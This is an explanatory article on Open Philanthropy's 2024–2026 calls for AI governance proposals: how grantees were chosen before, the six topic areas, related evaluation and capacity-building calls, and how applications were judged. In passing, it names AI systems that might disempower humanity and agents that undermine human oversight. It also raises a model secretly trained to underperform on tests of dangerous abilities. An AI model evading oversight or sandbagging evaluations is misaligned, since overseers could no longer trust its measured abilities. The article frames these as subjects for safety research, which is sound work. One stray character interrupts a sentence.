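# Open Philanthropy's public calls for AI governance proposals, 2024 to 2026

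## How Open Philanthropy chose AI governance grantees before 2024

Open Philanthropy is an American grantmaking organization that has supported work on the risks of artificial intelligence since 2015. In July 2024 it published its first request for proposals in AI governance, a standing invitation to apply for funding for work on the rules and institutions that shape how people build and use AI. The organization took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It closed the governance call on January 25, 2026, explaining in its *Request for Proposals* that it wanted to devote more staff time to finding gaps in the field and filling them itself. It had largely worked this way before 2024.

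### The funder and its field

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, a nonprofit that searches for unusually cost-effective charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Tuna and Moskovitz have committed to giving away the vast majority of their wealth within their lifetimes, and Coefficient Giving (2025) reported having helped them give over $4 billion. For most of its history, the organization operated "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures", its communications director wrote in Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). Other donors came later, and Alexander Berger, the chief executive, estimated that they accounted for about 15% of the funds the organization raised or directed in 2024 (Berger (2025), in *Our Progress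 in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, calls Good Ventures "our main funder"). The "open" in Open Philanthropy, a name that dates from 2014, referred to a willingness to consider many causes and an unusual degree of transparency, not to taking applications.

Formally, Open Philanthropy recommends a grant and somebody else pays it, usually Good Ventures or a fund that another charity holds. The distinction matters legally, but in practice a grantee who persuaded Open Philanthropy's staff almost always got the money. On its page about the grant process, Open Philanthropy counted more than 3,500 formal recommendations since its founding, and its partners had paid over 99.5% of them.

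Luke Muehlhauser, who led the governance grantmaking, described it in Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020). He used "AI governance" to mean the "norms, policies, laws, processes, politics, and institutions" that will affect what AI does to society, inside companies as well as governments. Open Philanthropy kept this separate from its grants for AI alignment, the technical problem of building systems that reliably do what their designers want. Its governance grantmaking focused mainly on "transformative AI", software that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did, and above all on the catastrophes such software might cause. Grantees did not have to share that concern, as long as Muehlhauser thought their work had a decent chance of improving the eventual outcome.

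### How an invited grant came about

In an open call, the funder publishes topics and criteria and waits for responses. An invited grant begins when a staff member learns of a承promising person or organization and starts a conversation that may lead to a grant. People the staff don't know aren't considered until someone on the staff notices them.

Helen Toner, who managed the logistics of grantmaking around 2016, said in *Our Grantmaking So Far* that Open Philanthropy tried to have at least one program officer who knew each of its fields closely, including the main organizations and the other funders. According to Toner, that person often heard of a possible grant when others in the field mentioned a group that needed money. Staff searched more actively mostly when they had a specific project or an unusual angle in mind. So even under the invited system, many grants began with somebody looking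 for funds, whose request reached Open Philanthropy through people it already knew.

The officer then decided whether to continue, largely by personal judgment. Toner named two patterns that staff found especially attractive. One was a capable person or group who shared much of the funder's values and had a reasonable idea but too little money. If the people were strong enough, staff did not want to worry much about the idea. The other was a proposal to build something the field obviously lacked. Before asking much of the grantee, the officer sought senior colleagues' agreement to express "strong interest". This step was meant to keep people from making a long case for a grant that Open Philanthropy would never recommend.

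One staff member then investigated the proposal in detail, generally starting with a one-hour call. Open Philanthropy later said that this stage typically took one to three months and two to ten hours of the grantee's time, and that the investigator might ask for an informal description of no more than a few pages. An investigation could take a week or less for an organization the staff knew well, and six to nine months or longer for a large or complicated project. The investigator then wrote up the case, senior leadership discussed it, usually within a week or two, and the recommendation went to the outside partner for legal checks and payment. In 2023 the median time from that handoff to payment was 25 days for an American nonprofit and 52 for a university.

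Much of the selection process depended on trust in individual officers. Under a rule that Toner reported in 2017, senior staff had to understand and support the case for at least half of an officer's grantmaking. Up to another 40% could go to grants they could imagine supporting if they knew more, and the last 10% needed only some basic checks. The rule was meant to let people with deep knowledge of a field fund work that had no track record or easily checked evidence behind it.

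Toner also said that Open Philanthropy preferred to talk to people and write the summary itself rather than request proposals, because applicants to foundations spend long hours preparing documents and tailoring them to each funder. This clearly helped the people whom staff contacted, but it did nothing for groups that no program officer had heard of. Those groups would not appear in any count of rejected applicants either.

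### Why there were few governance grants

In a footnote to his 2020 account, Muehlhauser listed all 37 grants that Open Philanthropy had made since 2015 at least partly because of AI governance. He guessed that governance work took more than 90% of the money in 22 of them and less than 35% in 11. The earliest went to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that was running its own open call for academic researchers. Open Philanthropy made 17 of the 37 grants in 2020 and only two in 2019.

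Eleven entries, close to a third of the list, are labeled "renewal" or "expansion", meaning further support for existing grantees. These include 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, and the Wilson Center, a think tank in Washington. Support also followed people between institutions, as with Allan Dafoe, a political scientist listed at Yale in 2017 and at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2018. This pattern could come from finding grantees through acquaintances or simply from renewing good grants. The list does not record how each contact began.

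Muehlhauser attributed the swings in annual spending to available staff time and, especially, to "which opportunities happen to be available and discovered". He also thought relatively few people in AI governance shared his team's focus on transformative AI, which he found understandable given how speculative the subject was.

A further obstacle was what he called sign uncertainty: not knowing whether success would do good or harm. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or it might favor AI development in countries with lower safety standards. Muehlhauser worked through the cost of such doubt with two imaginary grants of $1 million each. One has a 60% chance of achieving nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit:

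0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or $25,000 per unit.

The other has the same 40% chance of success, but a third of its failures do active harm:

0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × (−100) + 0.4 × 100 = 20 units, or $50,000 per unit.

The possibility of harm doubles the cost of each unit of expected benefit, even though the second grant is still twice as likely to help as to hurt. That can push a proposal below the funding bar, the expected value for money it must reach. Muehlhauser had encountered this problem more often in governance than in some of Open Philanthropy's other areas, such as technical alignment research.

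Muehlhauser was blunter in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), which he wrote in a personal capacity for readers who knew effective altruism, the movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. He said that since about 2015 his team had struggled to find enough good grants to spend money as quickly as it wished, and he saw three bottlenecks. First, perhaps only a few thousand people in the world were sympathetic to longtermism (roughly, giving great weight to the effects of present actions on the far future), and fewer still had the skills for AI governance. Second, the funder did not know which intermediate goals were worth pursuing, and hundreds of hours of discussion with veterans of the field had produced very little consensus. Third, research that might settle which goals to pursue was hard to define for people who did not already think in longtermist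 terms.

Muehlhauser wrote that the vast majority of Open Philanthropy's AI governance grantmaking had supported people who, as far as he knew, were not sympathetic to longtermism and might never have heard of it. Before 2024, people who did not share the funder's outlook could still get grants, and being unknown to its staff was a greater obstacle.

An open call could ease only some of these difficulties. It might attract capable people whom the staff had never met, but the staff would still need to know something about which goals were worth pursuing before they could publish a useful list of topics. In 2020 Muehlhauser had no concrete list of intermediate goals because his team's expectations were still changing too much. The 2024 call listed six subject areas. Growing clarity about what to fund probably helped make the call possible, though this is an inference from comparing the two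 texts.

### What people without an invitation could apply for

Open Philanthropy wrote in a 2023 version of its "how to apply" page that it expected to find most grants through "proactive searching and networking". It expected to fund very few unsolicited proposals, had no formal process for accepting them, and might not answer inquiries. People could still write in to suggest a grant for their own project or someone else's.

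Open Philanthropy already accepted some applications before it opened up further the following year. On the same page, it listed six programs that took applications and strongly encouraged people to use them. The programs covered organizers of university student groups, career development, outreach projects, new university courses, undergraduate scholarships and the translation of writing related to effective altruism. None was designed for organizations that wanted to do AI governance research.

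Individuals had been able to apply for support in AI policy for some years. In March 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended $593,540 for people pursuing or exploring careers in the field, with Muehlhauser as the investigator. Open Philanthropy's *Study and Training Related to AI Policy Careers* records that it "sought applications" for this support. These scholarships are among the 37 grants on his list. Open Philanthropy's later *Technology Policy Fellowship*, for people interested in American policy on AI and biotechnology, offered training, mentorship and a full-time placement in the Washington area. The 2022 cohort cost $2,869,940, according to Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)*, and some of that went to the fellows' host organizations. When the fellowship ended, Open Philanthropy pointed people interested in AI policy to a broader program, *Career development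 and transition funding*, which pays for graduate study, unpaid internships and periods of career exploration, among other things.

Groups could also apply for funding, but for a different kind of work. In July 2021, Asya Bergal and Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy asked for proposals for expanding the community of people trying to improve the long-term future, either through programs for promising young people or by spreading ideas to a wide audience. Applicants could send a brief pre-proposal at any time of year, and staff asked for more detail on those that interested them. Applicants who were unsure of their plans could request up to three months of funding to work them out.

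A year later Eli Rose, also of Open Philanthropy, published the outcomes. The call had drawn 94 applications, about 24 of which seemed unrelated to effective altruism or longtermism. Of the other 70, the staff funded 25 (36%, or 27% of all applications), rejected 28 and referred 15 to two smaller funds; one was still under review, and one applicant had apparently withdrawn. The grants came to more than $5 million. No comparable count is public for the governance call. Rose added that the number and quality of applications, not money, limited the program. Muehlhauser had made a similar complaint about governance, but the outreach program, unlike governance, took open applications. The outreach results are weak evidence of what a governance call would have drawn, since Open Philanthropy was asking for outreach on behalf of its own movement's ideas and advertised on that movement's forum. In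 2024 Rose and Bergal replaced the outreach call with two others, one of them the capacity-building call, which funds work that brings people into fields concerned with AI risk and supports them there.

In October 2021, Open Philanthropy asked technical researchers to propose alignment projects that work with deep learning systems, the kind of AI that learns from large amounts of data. The topics in abergal's *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP* (2021) included interpretability, the study of what goes on inside such systems. There was no equivalent call for governance projects. In the early 2020s, a student who wanted to train for AI policy could apply to a program, but a think tank with an AI policy project depended on someone at Open Philanthropy taking an interest.

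The governance call changed that. Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals* described it as a new initiative and said the funder was uncertain how much interest to expect. Anyone in any country could apply, whether they worked at a university, a nonprofit or a company, or independently. They could ask for money for a research project, a training program or other defined piece of work. Existing organizations could also ask for general support, which they could spend as they chose, but they had to meet a higher standard to get it. Individuals who wanted funding for their own studies or a career change still had to use the older program.

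Staff kept looking for grantees themselves while the call was open, and invitation is still the usual route to funding across the organization. Coefficient Giving says in *Grantmaking Process* that its team identifies most grantees directly and that it "occasionally" runs open calls.

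## What the calls asked for

Open Philanthropy opened its governance call, a request for proposals (RFP), on July 17, 2024, with Julian Hazell's *Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy RFP* (2024). When the governance team later advertised for a policy adviser, Open Philanthropy referred candidates to the call as a statement of the team's priorities.

Open Philanthropy asked for work in six subject areas. A project could span several, and staff would consider an exceptional proposal outside all six, but every project had to bear on the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, which Open Philanthropy thought could happen within about 15 years. A footnote gave examples of such catastrophes. AI systems that pursue goals their makers never intended might permanently disempower humanity or wipe it out. AI might help someone build biological or other weapons of mass destruction, or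 develop them by itself. Very rapid technological progress might upset institutions and the balance of power between states, perhaps irreversibly.

### The six subject areas

Technical AI governance meant developing tools that make rules about AI more effective or more feasible, and answering technical questions that bear on governance decisions. Open Philanthropy's first example was compute governance, which means governing AI through control over computing power. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips, and only a few companies make them, so chips are easier to count and track than software. A government could require developers to report any training run above a certain number of operations, and then ask for safety tests of the resulting model. The threshold is difficult to set because training methods improve. If it were 10^26 operations and methods became twice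 as efficient every year, a model that just reaches the threshold today would need only a quarter as many operations in two years, and its developer would no longer have to report it. The call's sample projects included *Secure, Governable Chips*, on building controls into the hardware, and a study of the semiconductor supply chain.

Policy development meant turning an idea for a law or regulation into a proposal detailed enough for policymakers to debate and carry out. For example, *Frontier AI Regulation*, another of the sample projects, discusses licensing as a way to govern the most capable models. A developer would need a regulator's permission to release such a model, and would have to show that it met safety standards. That leaves most of the details undecided, including which models need a license, which agency could judge them, what counts as evidence, and what to do about a model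 that people can already download. A think tank could apply for money to answer those questions for one country. It could also apply to argue against licensing, since Open Philanthropy welcomed research showing that a policy would be unfeasible or unwise. This was sensible, given Muehlhauser's worry about funding policies that turn out to do harm.

Under frontier company policy, Open Philanthropy sought practices that developers of the most capable models could adopt voluntarily or that governments could require of them, such as incident reporting, outside audits and "if-then commitments". In an if-then commitment, a company promises in advance to do something specific, such as pausing training or tightening security, if its models reach a certain level of capability. For example, the threshold might be the ability to guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. The company then tests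 each new model for that ability and, if a model has it, delays release until safeguards keep users from getting such help. In its later call on evaluations, Open Philanthropy pointed out that people who disagree about the pace of AI progress can still agree on such a promise. Someone who thinks the threshold is decades away expects the promise to be little burden for now. But the commitment fails if the test misses the ability, and a company can withdraw a voluntary promise. One of the call's examples of a project on frontier company policy was a website that tracks the companies' safety commitments.

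International AI governance covered cooperation among governments, especially the most important states. Verification is an obvious mechanism to study, though Open Philanthropy did not single one out here. Suppose two countries agree not to train models above a certain size without safety tests. Each has reason to cheat if it suspects the other, and neither wants foreign inspectors reading its companies' code. They need a way to check how much computing a data center has done without learning much else. That would draw on the "privacy-preserving transparency mechanisms" that the call listed under technical governance. Existing cooperation is less ambitious. Open Philanthropy noted that after a 2024 summit in Seoul, a network of national AI safety institutes had committed to sharing information about tests of AI capabilities. A historian could also apply, for example to study how inspectors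 checked compliance with earlier agreements on dangerous technology.

The area called "law" included legal frameworks for AI, legislative drafting, liability and antitrust. Liability rules decide who pays when AI causes harm. Under a negligence rule, the developer pays only if the victim shows that it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays even if it was careful. Either rule gives a company a reason to prevent accidents, but the incentive weakens for the very large harms that concerned Open Philanthropy, because a company worth $10 billion can lose only $10 billion, even if the damage comes to $1 trillion. A legal scholar might therefore study whether developers should have to carry insurance. The published example was *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*. Antitrust matters because a court may treat competitors who agree to slow down together as a cartel.

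Strategic analysis and threat modeling was the broadest area. A threat model sets out the steps by which a harm could come about, to show where people could interrupt it. Open Philanthropy also wanted work on timelines (when transformative AI might arrive) and takeoff speeds (how quickly AI would improve from there). It named reference class forecasting as one method, which starts from the record of comparable cases. If 3 of 20 earlier technologies went from first demonstration to widespread use within ten years, a forecaster would start at 15% for the next one and adjust for whatever makes it unusual. The forecast depends heavily on which cases are chosen, and people who expect AI to change the world tend to doubt that any earlier technology is a good comparison. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, another sample project, supplies data for forecasts of this kind.

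### Research, training, general support and everything else

Applicants could propose research, a training or mentorship program, general support for an organization, or another project in any of these areas.

Research could be technical work, a policy report, legal analysis or an ordinary academic paper. As well as original work, Open Philanthropy wanted people to review existing research and make it easier to use. Besides the works already named, its examples were *Model Evaluations for Extreme Risks* and an explainer on emergent abilities, which appear in larger language models but not smaller ones.

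Training programs could prepare people for jobs in AI governance or help officials and people in industry understand the risks. Here Open Philanthropy gave eight examples:

- the Wilson Center's Artificial Intelligence Lab
- research fellowships at the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI)
- the Horizon Institute for Public Service's fellowship
- BlueDot Impact's course on AI governance
- the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's policy fellowship
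- the Talos Fellowship
- the visiting researcher program at Constellation
- versions of an alignment workshop by the nonprofit FAR.AI that would focus on governance

Most entries on the list were existing programs, and GovAI and the Wilson Center were already Open Philanthropy grantees in 2020. A newcomer could learn from the list what kinds of programs the funder liked.

General support was for existing organizations that wanted to continue work they had done well. Those that wanted to go in a new direction were supposed to apply for a project grant. A university department, a laboratory, or a project operating under another charity's legal status could count as an organization. Open Philanthropy could give general support only to American charities, their foreign equivalents, and 501(c)(4) groups, which are American nonprofits with more freedom to lobby than charities have. It linked to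 earlier grants in both governance and technical safety instead of giving hypothetical examples, and warned that its priorities had changed since it made some of those grants.

"Other projects" included conferences, a database of AI incidents, a publication on AI governance, tools for monitoring AI capabilities, and online demonstrations of those capabilities. Open Philanthropy also suggested bug bounties, which pay people who find security flaws in AI systems. It expected proposals outside the first three types to succeed less often. Founders could apply if a focused project needed a new organization, but Open Philanthropy discouraged plans for organizations with many aims.

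### What the focus on catastrophe left out

Open Philanthropy excluded governance work without "likely major relevance to global catastrophic risks from AI". It didn't list the excluded subjects, but they would include most work on bias in hiring or lending software, consumer privacy, and workers displaced by automation. These subjects are a large part of what many people mean by AI governance. Muehlhauser had noted that few people in the field shared the funder's focus, so the exclusion probably put much existing work out of scope.

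Some projects on these subjects could still qualify. A way to inspect AI companies while protecting private data would fit under technical governance. Research on job losses might qualify if it dealt with automation fast enough to destabilize governments, because the footnote on extreme risks included such disruption. Even a good study of whether a bank's software treats applicants fairly would be much less likely to qualify.

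Open Philanthropy's *AI Program Update* (2025) gives three reasons for directing most of its AI funding at the worst outcomes. Preventing a catastrophe benefits everybody, so no company can charge for it and markets neglect it. Competition pushes developers to spend too little on safety. Governments and civil society had also been slow to respond. The first two reasons apply to some smaller harms too, since a company may gain by ignoring bias or invading its users' privacy. The case for focusing on catastrophe therefore also depends on its scale and on the judgment that it is likely enough to plan for. Someone who rejects that judgment has little reason to accept the exclusion of smaller harms.

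The funder said that familiarity with its general outlook would probably improve applicants' chances, and it suggested readings such as *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* But applicants didn't have to agree with the funder on everything, and it expected many strong applicants to hold views quite different from those of most of its AI staff.

Another part of the organization later called for some of the excluded work. In June 2026, almost five months after the governance call closed, Mousa (2026) invited research, policy work and new organizations concerned with AI's effects on health and incomes, especially in poorer countries, in *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI*. The suggested projects included a quarterly tracker of how AI affects outsourcing jobs. The new call excluded work mainly about extinction or similar catastrophes, the reverse of the governance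 call's exclusion. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) put the call's expected budget at $10 million to $30 million and its deadline at August 21. Work on fairness or consumer privacy would still have had to show an effect on health or economic outcomes to have a chance of funding.

### Separate calls for tests of AI systems

The governance call also excluded proposals that fit better under one of Open Philanthropy's other active AI calls. It included evaluations, the tests that measure what AI systems can do, under both technical governance and frontier company policy, but Open Philanthropy asked for most of the detailed scientific work on them elsewhere.

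Open Philanthropy had started in November 2023 with a call for benchmarks, standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems. The benchmarks were for agents, systems built from large language models (LLMs) that use tools such as a web browser to pursue a goal over many steps. Open Philanthropy considered existing tests too easy or too artificial to settle whether agents would soon replace people in major professions or cause destruction on a large scale. It wanted some tasks that would take a human expert at least a few hours, and it preferred scoring that could register partial progress. One example it gave of a task that would really matter was Mustafa Suleyman's proposal to ask an AI system to make a million dollars. Staff considered whether better benchmarks might speed up dangerous AI development and decided that the benefits outweighed the risk. They turned away proposals to measure an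 AI's values or fairness because the aim was to find out how competent agents were. Berger credits the technical safety team with these benchmark grants. The call funded $25 million in grants and closed on July 26, 2024, nine days after the governance call opened.

A smaller companion call, *Studying and Forecasting the Real-World Impacts of Systems Built from LLMs*, covered the same question more broadly. It suggested controlled trials of whether AI makes workers more productive, polls of users, interviews with companies that deploy agents, and surveys of expert forecasts. Open Philanthropy closed it in May 2024 after awarding $2 million in grants. Some of this work would have fit under strategic analysis in the later governance call.

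The evaluations call followed in early 2025. Open Philanthropy's web page for the program, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, listed it alongside the governance call and a call for technical safety research. Catherine Brewer wrote most of the text, working with Alex Lawsen. Open Philanthropy's staff profile, *Catherine Brewer*, lists Brewer as program associate for AI governance and policy, so the governance team very likely ran the call.

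Open Philanthropy divided the call into three parts. The first was for benchmarks directly relevant to catastrophe. Applicants could test whether agents could do AI research themselves, win in unfamiliar competitive environments, carry out a cyberattack from start to finish, or undermine human oversight. The tasks now had to be harder, ideally taking world-class experts days, so that a high score would be strong evidence of danger. Many earlier tests could give only weak reassurance when a model failed. Staff also worried that models would quickly master any new test. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, scores had risen from under 2% to 25% by the time of the call.

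The second part concerned the science of evaluations. A test shows what a model can do under the conditions of that test, but better tools or instructions may later make the same model much more capable, and researchers had only a limited ability to predict by how much. Open Philanthropy wanted to know, for instance, whether cheap tests could predict the results of expensive ones, and whether a developer could secretly train a model to do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. This part was open to research on capabilities in general, as long as the findings could apply to risky ones.

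The third part dealt with access for outside evaluators. They need enough access to a model to test it properly, but each person with access raises the risk of theft. Open Philanthropy asked how much access different tests require, and whether evaluators could check a model without seeing its inner workings. One approach uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer. The developer would put the model inside, the evaluator would add the test, and only the result would come out. Another uses zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical way for a company to prove a claim about its model without revealing the model. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that these methods would need significant breakthroughs to work for the largest systems.

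Open Philanthropy's *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance* announced the call, and a reader named Søren questioned whether the work would help. Søren thought that the companies' safety frameworks were "safety-washing", so tests that fed into them would support governance that didn't work, and that benchmarks of the existing kind couldn't lead to any useful decision. A staff member replied that the companies were not the main audience and that voluntary frameworks should not decide such matters in the long run. The staff member thought the existing tests gave some evidence about real threats but had to become harder and more robust before anyone relied on them. Søren's objection is much stronger if only the companies, and not governments, eventually act on the results.

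Applications to the evaluations call were due by April 1, 2025. A week earlier, a staff member wrote in *Evals projects I'd like to see* that many strong benchmark proposals had come in, and asked for more on outside access and the science of evaluations. On April 14 Open Philanthropy confirmed that the call had closed and invited people with suitable proposals to use the governance call instead. The evaluations call had its own detailed agenda and lasted about two months, while the governance call ran for a little over 18 months.

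### Bringing people into the field

Training for AI governance was one of the governance call's four proposal types, but most of the broader effort to bring people into work on AI risk came under the capacity-building call. Rose and Bergal announced that call in August 2024 for Open Philanthropy's Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building team, which was separate from the governance team. They wanted to recruit and support people, and to fund projects that would improve public discussion of transformative AI. The fields included technical alignment research, information security, the economics of AI and governance.

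Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* mentions a wide range of eligible projects, including a retreat for law students, a conference for economists, a documentary series, a book about life before and after transformative AI, career advice and shared offices. Individuals and organizations could apply, and part-time projects were welcome. The call was not mainly for direct research, so a university laboratory was unlikely to get general funding for its studies but might get money for a mentorship program.

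The capacity-building call overlapped with the governance call. Both gave BlueDot's governance course as an example, and both accepted events. If a proposal also fit another team's call, Rose and Bergal preferred that the applicant use that one, and they mentioned the governance call in particular. A fellowship for future AI policy staff should therefore have gone to the governance team, even though its purpose was to build the field. The capacity-building call suited local groups, general media projects and programs that served several fields.

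It also stayed open after the governance call closed. Applications were open "until further notice", and UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026) was still advertising it to faculty on March 20, 2026, nearly two months later. An organizer with a governance training program could still apply there.

The table places five projects, each adapted from the funder's own examples or requests.

| Sample project | Where to apply | Why |
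|---|---|---|
| Computer chips with built-in controls that help enforce rules on AI training | Governance call | Research in technical AI governance |
| A summer fellowship for people entering AI policy | Governance call until January 25, 2026; capacity-building call after that | It fit both calls, and the capacity-building team preferred that applicants use the other one |
| A test of whether an AI agent can carry out a complete cyberattack | Evaluations call in early 2025; governance call after it closed | A benchmark directly relevant to catastrophe |
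| A New York reading group for engineers who want to learn about AI safety | Capacity-building call | It brings people into the field and involves no direct governance research |
| A quarterly tracker of AI's effects on outsourcing jobs in poorer countries | Global health and wellbeing call, June to August 2026 | It concerns jobs and incomes, with no major link to catastrophic risk |

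## How an application was judged

Applicants to the governance call first submitted an expression of interest, which was a short form. Open Philanthropy suggested that applicants who already had a plan spend at most an hour on the form. They could include several types of proposal on one form or send a separate form for each idea. Staff read the forms as they arrived and aimed to reply within three weeks, though they expected most applicants to hear within one.

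If staff liked the idea, they usually asked for a full proposal. The applicant now had to choose one main type of proposal and fill in a longer form, which Open Philanthropy expected to take two to six hours. Staff again aimed to reply within three weeks, this time to say whether they would open a grant investigation. They sometimes asked outside advisers for help, which could delay the reply.

From there the process was much the same as for invited grantees. The applicant could still change the plan in discussion with the investigator and settle the final budget. The final legal checks took longer for groups that are not charities under US law. For-profit companies could also get money, but only for a specific project, and Open Philanthropy expected to make few such grants.

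The table combines the call's targets with Open Philanthropy's general estimates for the later stages.

| Stage | Applicant's time | Funder's time |
|---|---|---|
| Expression of interest | Up to 1 hour | Reply within 3 weeks |
| Full proposal | 2 to 6 hours | Reply within 3 weeks |
| Grant investigation | 2 to 10 hours | 1 to 3 months |
| Internal decision | Usually none | 1 to 2 weeks |
| Legal checks and payment, for a simple grant | 2 to 3 hours | About a month |

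An applicant needed three to seven hours of work and up to six weeks of waiting to reach an investigation. A successful applicant with a simple grant would spend 7 to 20 hours in all. If both replies took the full three weeks, the money would arrive about 15 to 25 weeks after the first form. Both estimates in weeks exclude the time between the first reply and the full proposal.

These figures are targets and rough estimates. Coefficient Giving has published measured times only for the last stage, from formal approval to payment. In 2024 the median was 22 days for individuals and for American nonprofits other than universities, 50 days for American universities and 76 days for foreign universities. Coefficient Giving now also says that an investigation takes around 20 hours of the grantee's time, twice the top of the earlier range, which would bring the total to between 25 and 30 hours. Some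 applicants may avoid part of this work, because staff can take a proposal from an open call directly to the internal decision.

Open Philanthropy's *Grant investigation policy* allowed some teams to compensate applicants who went through most of this process but received no grant. These teams could pay up to $2,500 for the first 2 to 10 hours and up to $250 for each further hour, so someone who had reasonably spent 16 hours might receive as much as $4,000. Payment was discretionary, and Open Philanthropy did not name the teams, so it's unclear whether governance applicants could receive it.

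The short first form was meant to save time for both applicants and staff. Suppose 100 people each take an hour to fill in the form, and staff invite 20 of them to write full proposals, which take four hours each. The applicants spend 180 hours in total (100 + 20 × 4), compared with 400 if everyone had to write a full proposal at the start. This partly addresses Toner's old complaint that foundations make applicants spend long hours on documents.

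Most applicants rejected at the first stage got no feedback, because Open Philanthropy expected many submissions and wanted to spend its time on the most promising ones. These applicants couldn't tell whether their idea was out of scope, badly explained or only just below the funding bar. Open Philanthropy raised that bar in October 2024 because it was short of staff, so a proposal that would have gone forward a few months earlier might be rejected after that.

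### The six criteria

Open Philanthropy named six criteria: theory of change, track record, strategic judgment, project risks, cost-effectiveness and scale. It judged each application as a whole and published no weights for the criteria. The first three criteria mattered most in the expression of interest, and staff considered all six in the full review.

A theory of change explains how the work would lead to the intended result, in this case a less likely or less severe AI catastrophe. Someone who wants to draft a law on incident reporting might argue that legislators lack a workable text, that they would pass a good one, that the law would reveal serious incidents, and that regulators would then deal with the causes. Staff considered whether such an account was plausible and whether it justified the activities the applicant wanted to pay for. Each additional uncertain step lowers the chance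 of success. If each of these four steps has a 70% chance of working, given that the earlier ones have, the whole plan has a 24% chance. For research, Open Philanthropy suggested the simpler test of asking whether any of the most plausible findings would have concrete implications for strategy or policy. It also liked researchers to have a specific audience in mind and to say which nearby questions they would not address.

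Track record meant a history of running similar projects well, or other signs that the applicant would succeed. How much the lack of one hurt a newcomer depended on the type of project. A training program needed either a solid record or a compelling case that it would reduce catastrophic risk. A researcher without a record could still win funding for a promising and tightly defined project, preferably with named advisers who knew the subject. This preference may favor people with established connections.

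Open Philanthropy used "strategic judgment" to mean the ability to make good decisions under uncertainty or time pressure. It also wanted grantees to show "reasoning transparency" and be "scope sensitive", terms that may have been new to many applicants from outside effective altruism.

Reasoning transparency means explaining how you reached a conclusion so that a reader can judge how far to rely on it. Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking* describes much the same habit of communicating "assumptions, evidence, and uncertainties clearly". (Longview advises large donors, and was one of the other funders to which Open Philanthropy directed applicants.) An applicant who writes "this policy will make AI safer" gives the reader little to check. A statement that sounds less confident is more useful if staff can test it. For example, the applicant could write that the policy has perhaps a 30% chance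 of adoption, that the estimate rests mainly on conversations with two officials, and that nobody has yet studied what the policy would cost.

Scope sensitivity means weighing effects in proportion to their size when making a decision. Suppose one reporting rule would cover a company that trains 5% of the most capable models, and another would cover companies that train 90% of them. If both rules are equally likely to pass and to work, a scope-sensitive person treats the second as about 18 times as valuable, and would pursue it even if it were several times harder to pass. People often treat the two as roughly equal because both are reporting rules.

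Two of the three main criteria on the first form, track record and strategic judgment, are about the applicant more than the project. The open call was similar in this way to the invited system, in which staff who trusted the people did not want to worry much about the idea. But in the open call, staff had to judge a stranger from what the applicant could write in about an hour.

The other criteria needed more detail than a short form could hold. For project risks, staff wanted applicants to identify the main ways a project could fail or do harm. Applicants had to show that they could distinguish large and likely risks from remote ones, not list every possible problem. Projects did not have to be free of risk. This criterion relates directly to Muehlhauser's worry about governance grants that backfire, though it relies on applicants to describe the dangers of their own plans.

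Open Philanthropy judged cost-effectiveness partly by whether the budget was reasonable for the work. It also considered demands on other people, such as the time of collaborators and of those who had to evaluate the project. A study with a small budget would therefore be less cost-effective if it needed long interviews with 50 busy officials.

### Grant size and general support

Scale was the criterion with the clearest numbers. For a first grant, Open Philanthropy typically preferred to give between $200,000 and $2 million a year for one or two years, or $200,000 to $4 million in total. It set no maximum. If the project went well, staff would consider renewing the grant, possibly at a larger size, and they could add money before the first period ended if there was clear early evidence of success. A modest first grant limits the loss if staff have misjudged a group they barely know, and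 it gives them evidence for deciding on the next grant.

That evidence came mainly from conversations. Investigators generally checked on projects about every six months, by phone or with a form. Coefficient Giving does not require formal written reports by default, but the law sometimes does, typically for grants to individuals, for-profit companies and foreign groups without American tax-exempt status, and for grants that involve lobbying. A renewal needs a new investigation, which can be faster than the first.

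Projects that needed less than $200,000 a year were supposed to look for money elsewhere. Open Philanthropy would still consider them if other funders had turned them down.

Open Philanthropy had no set number of grants to award and intended to fund, or recommend to other donors, every application that met its standard. The standard was higher for general support because it is harder to assess than a project grant. Staff have to judge what the whole organization will do with more money, including on plans it hasn't made yet, rather than whether one piece of work is worth its cost. Open Philanthropy therefore looked for evidence of competent management, such as up-to-date accounts, enough cash in reserve and a history of finishing projects on time and within budget.

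### Sharing an application with other donors

Applicants could also receive money from donors other than Good Ventures. More than 20 other philanthropists had told Open Philanthropy that they wanted to hear about grants it recommended in this area, and applicants could say whether staff might share their materials with other funders. In a footnote to the call, Open Philanthropy estimated that these donors would probably give more than $50 million in total to the field in 2024. It estimated that all philanthropy motivated by catastrophic risks from AI probably came to less than $200 million a year. If both estimates were right, the other donors supplied more than a quarter of the money.

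According to the same footnote, however, these donors did not act on most of the recommendations they received. Each gave far less than Open Philanthropy did, usually had other advisers, and was typically interested in only a narrow part of what staff recommended. Some proposals that staff liked would therefore go unfunded.

Open Philanthropy nevertheless told applicants that giving permission would make them "substantially more likely to be funded". The two statements are compatible. Suppose, using invented percentages, that an application has a 20% chance of money from Good Ventures and, if that fails, only a 10% chance of money from another donor. Its overall chance is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 28%, which is two-fifths higher than with Good Ventures alone. The other donors probably made less difference for applicants whom the staff had rejected, since those donors had asked to hear about Open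 Philanthropy's recommendations.

### One team, two budgets

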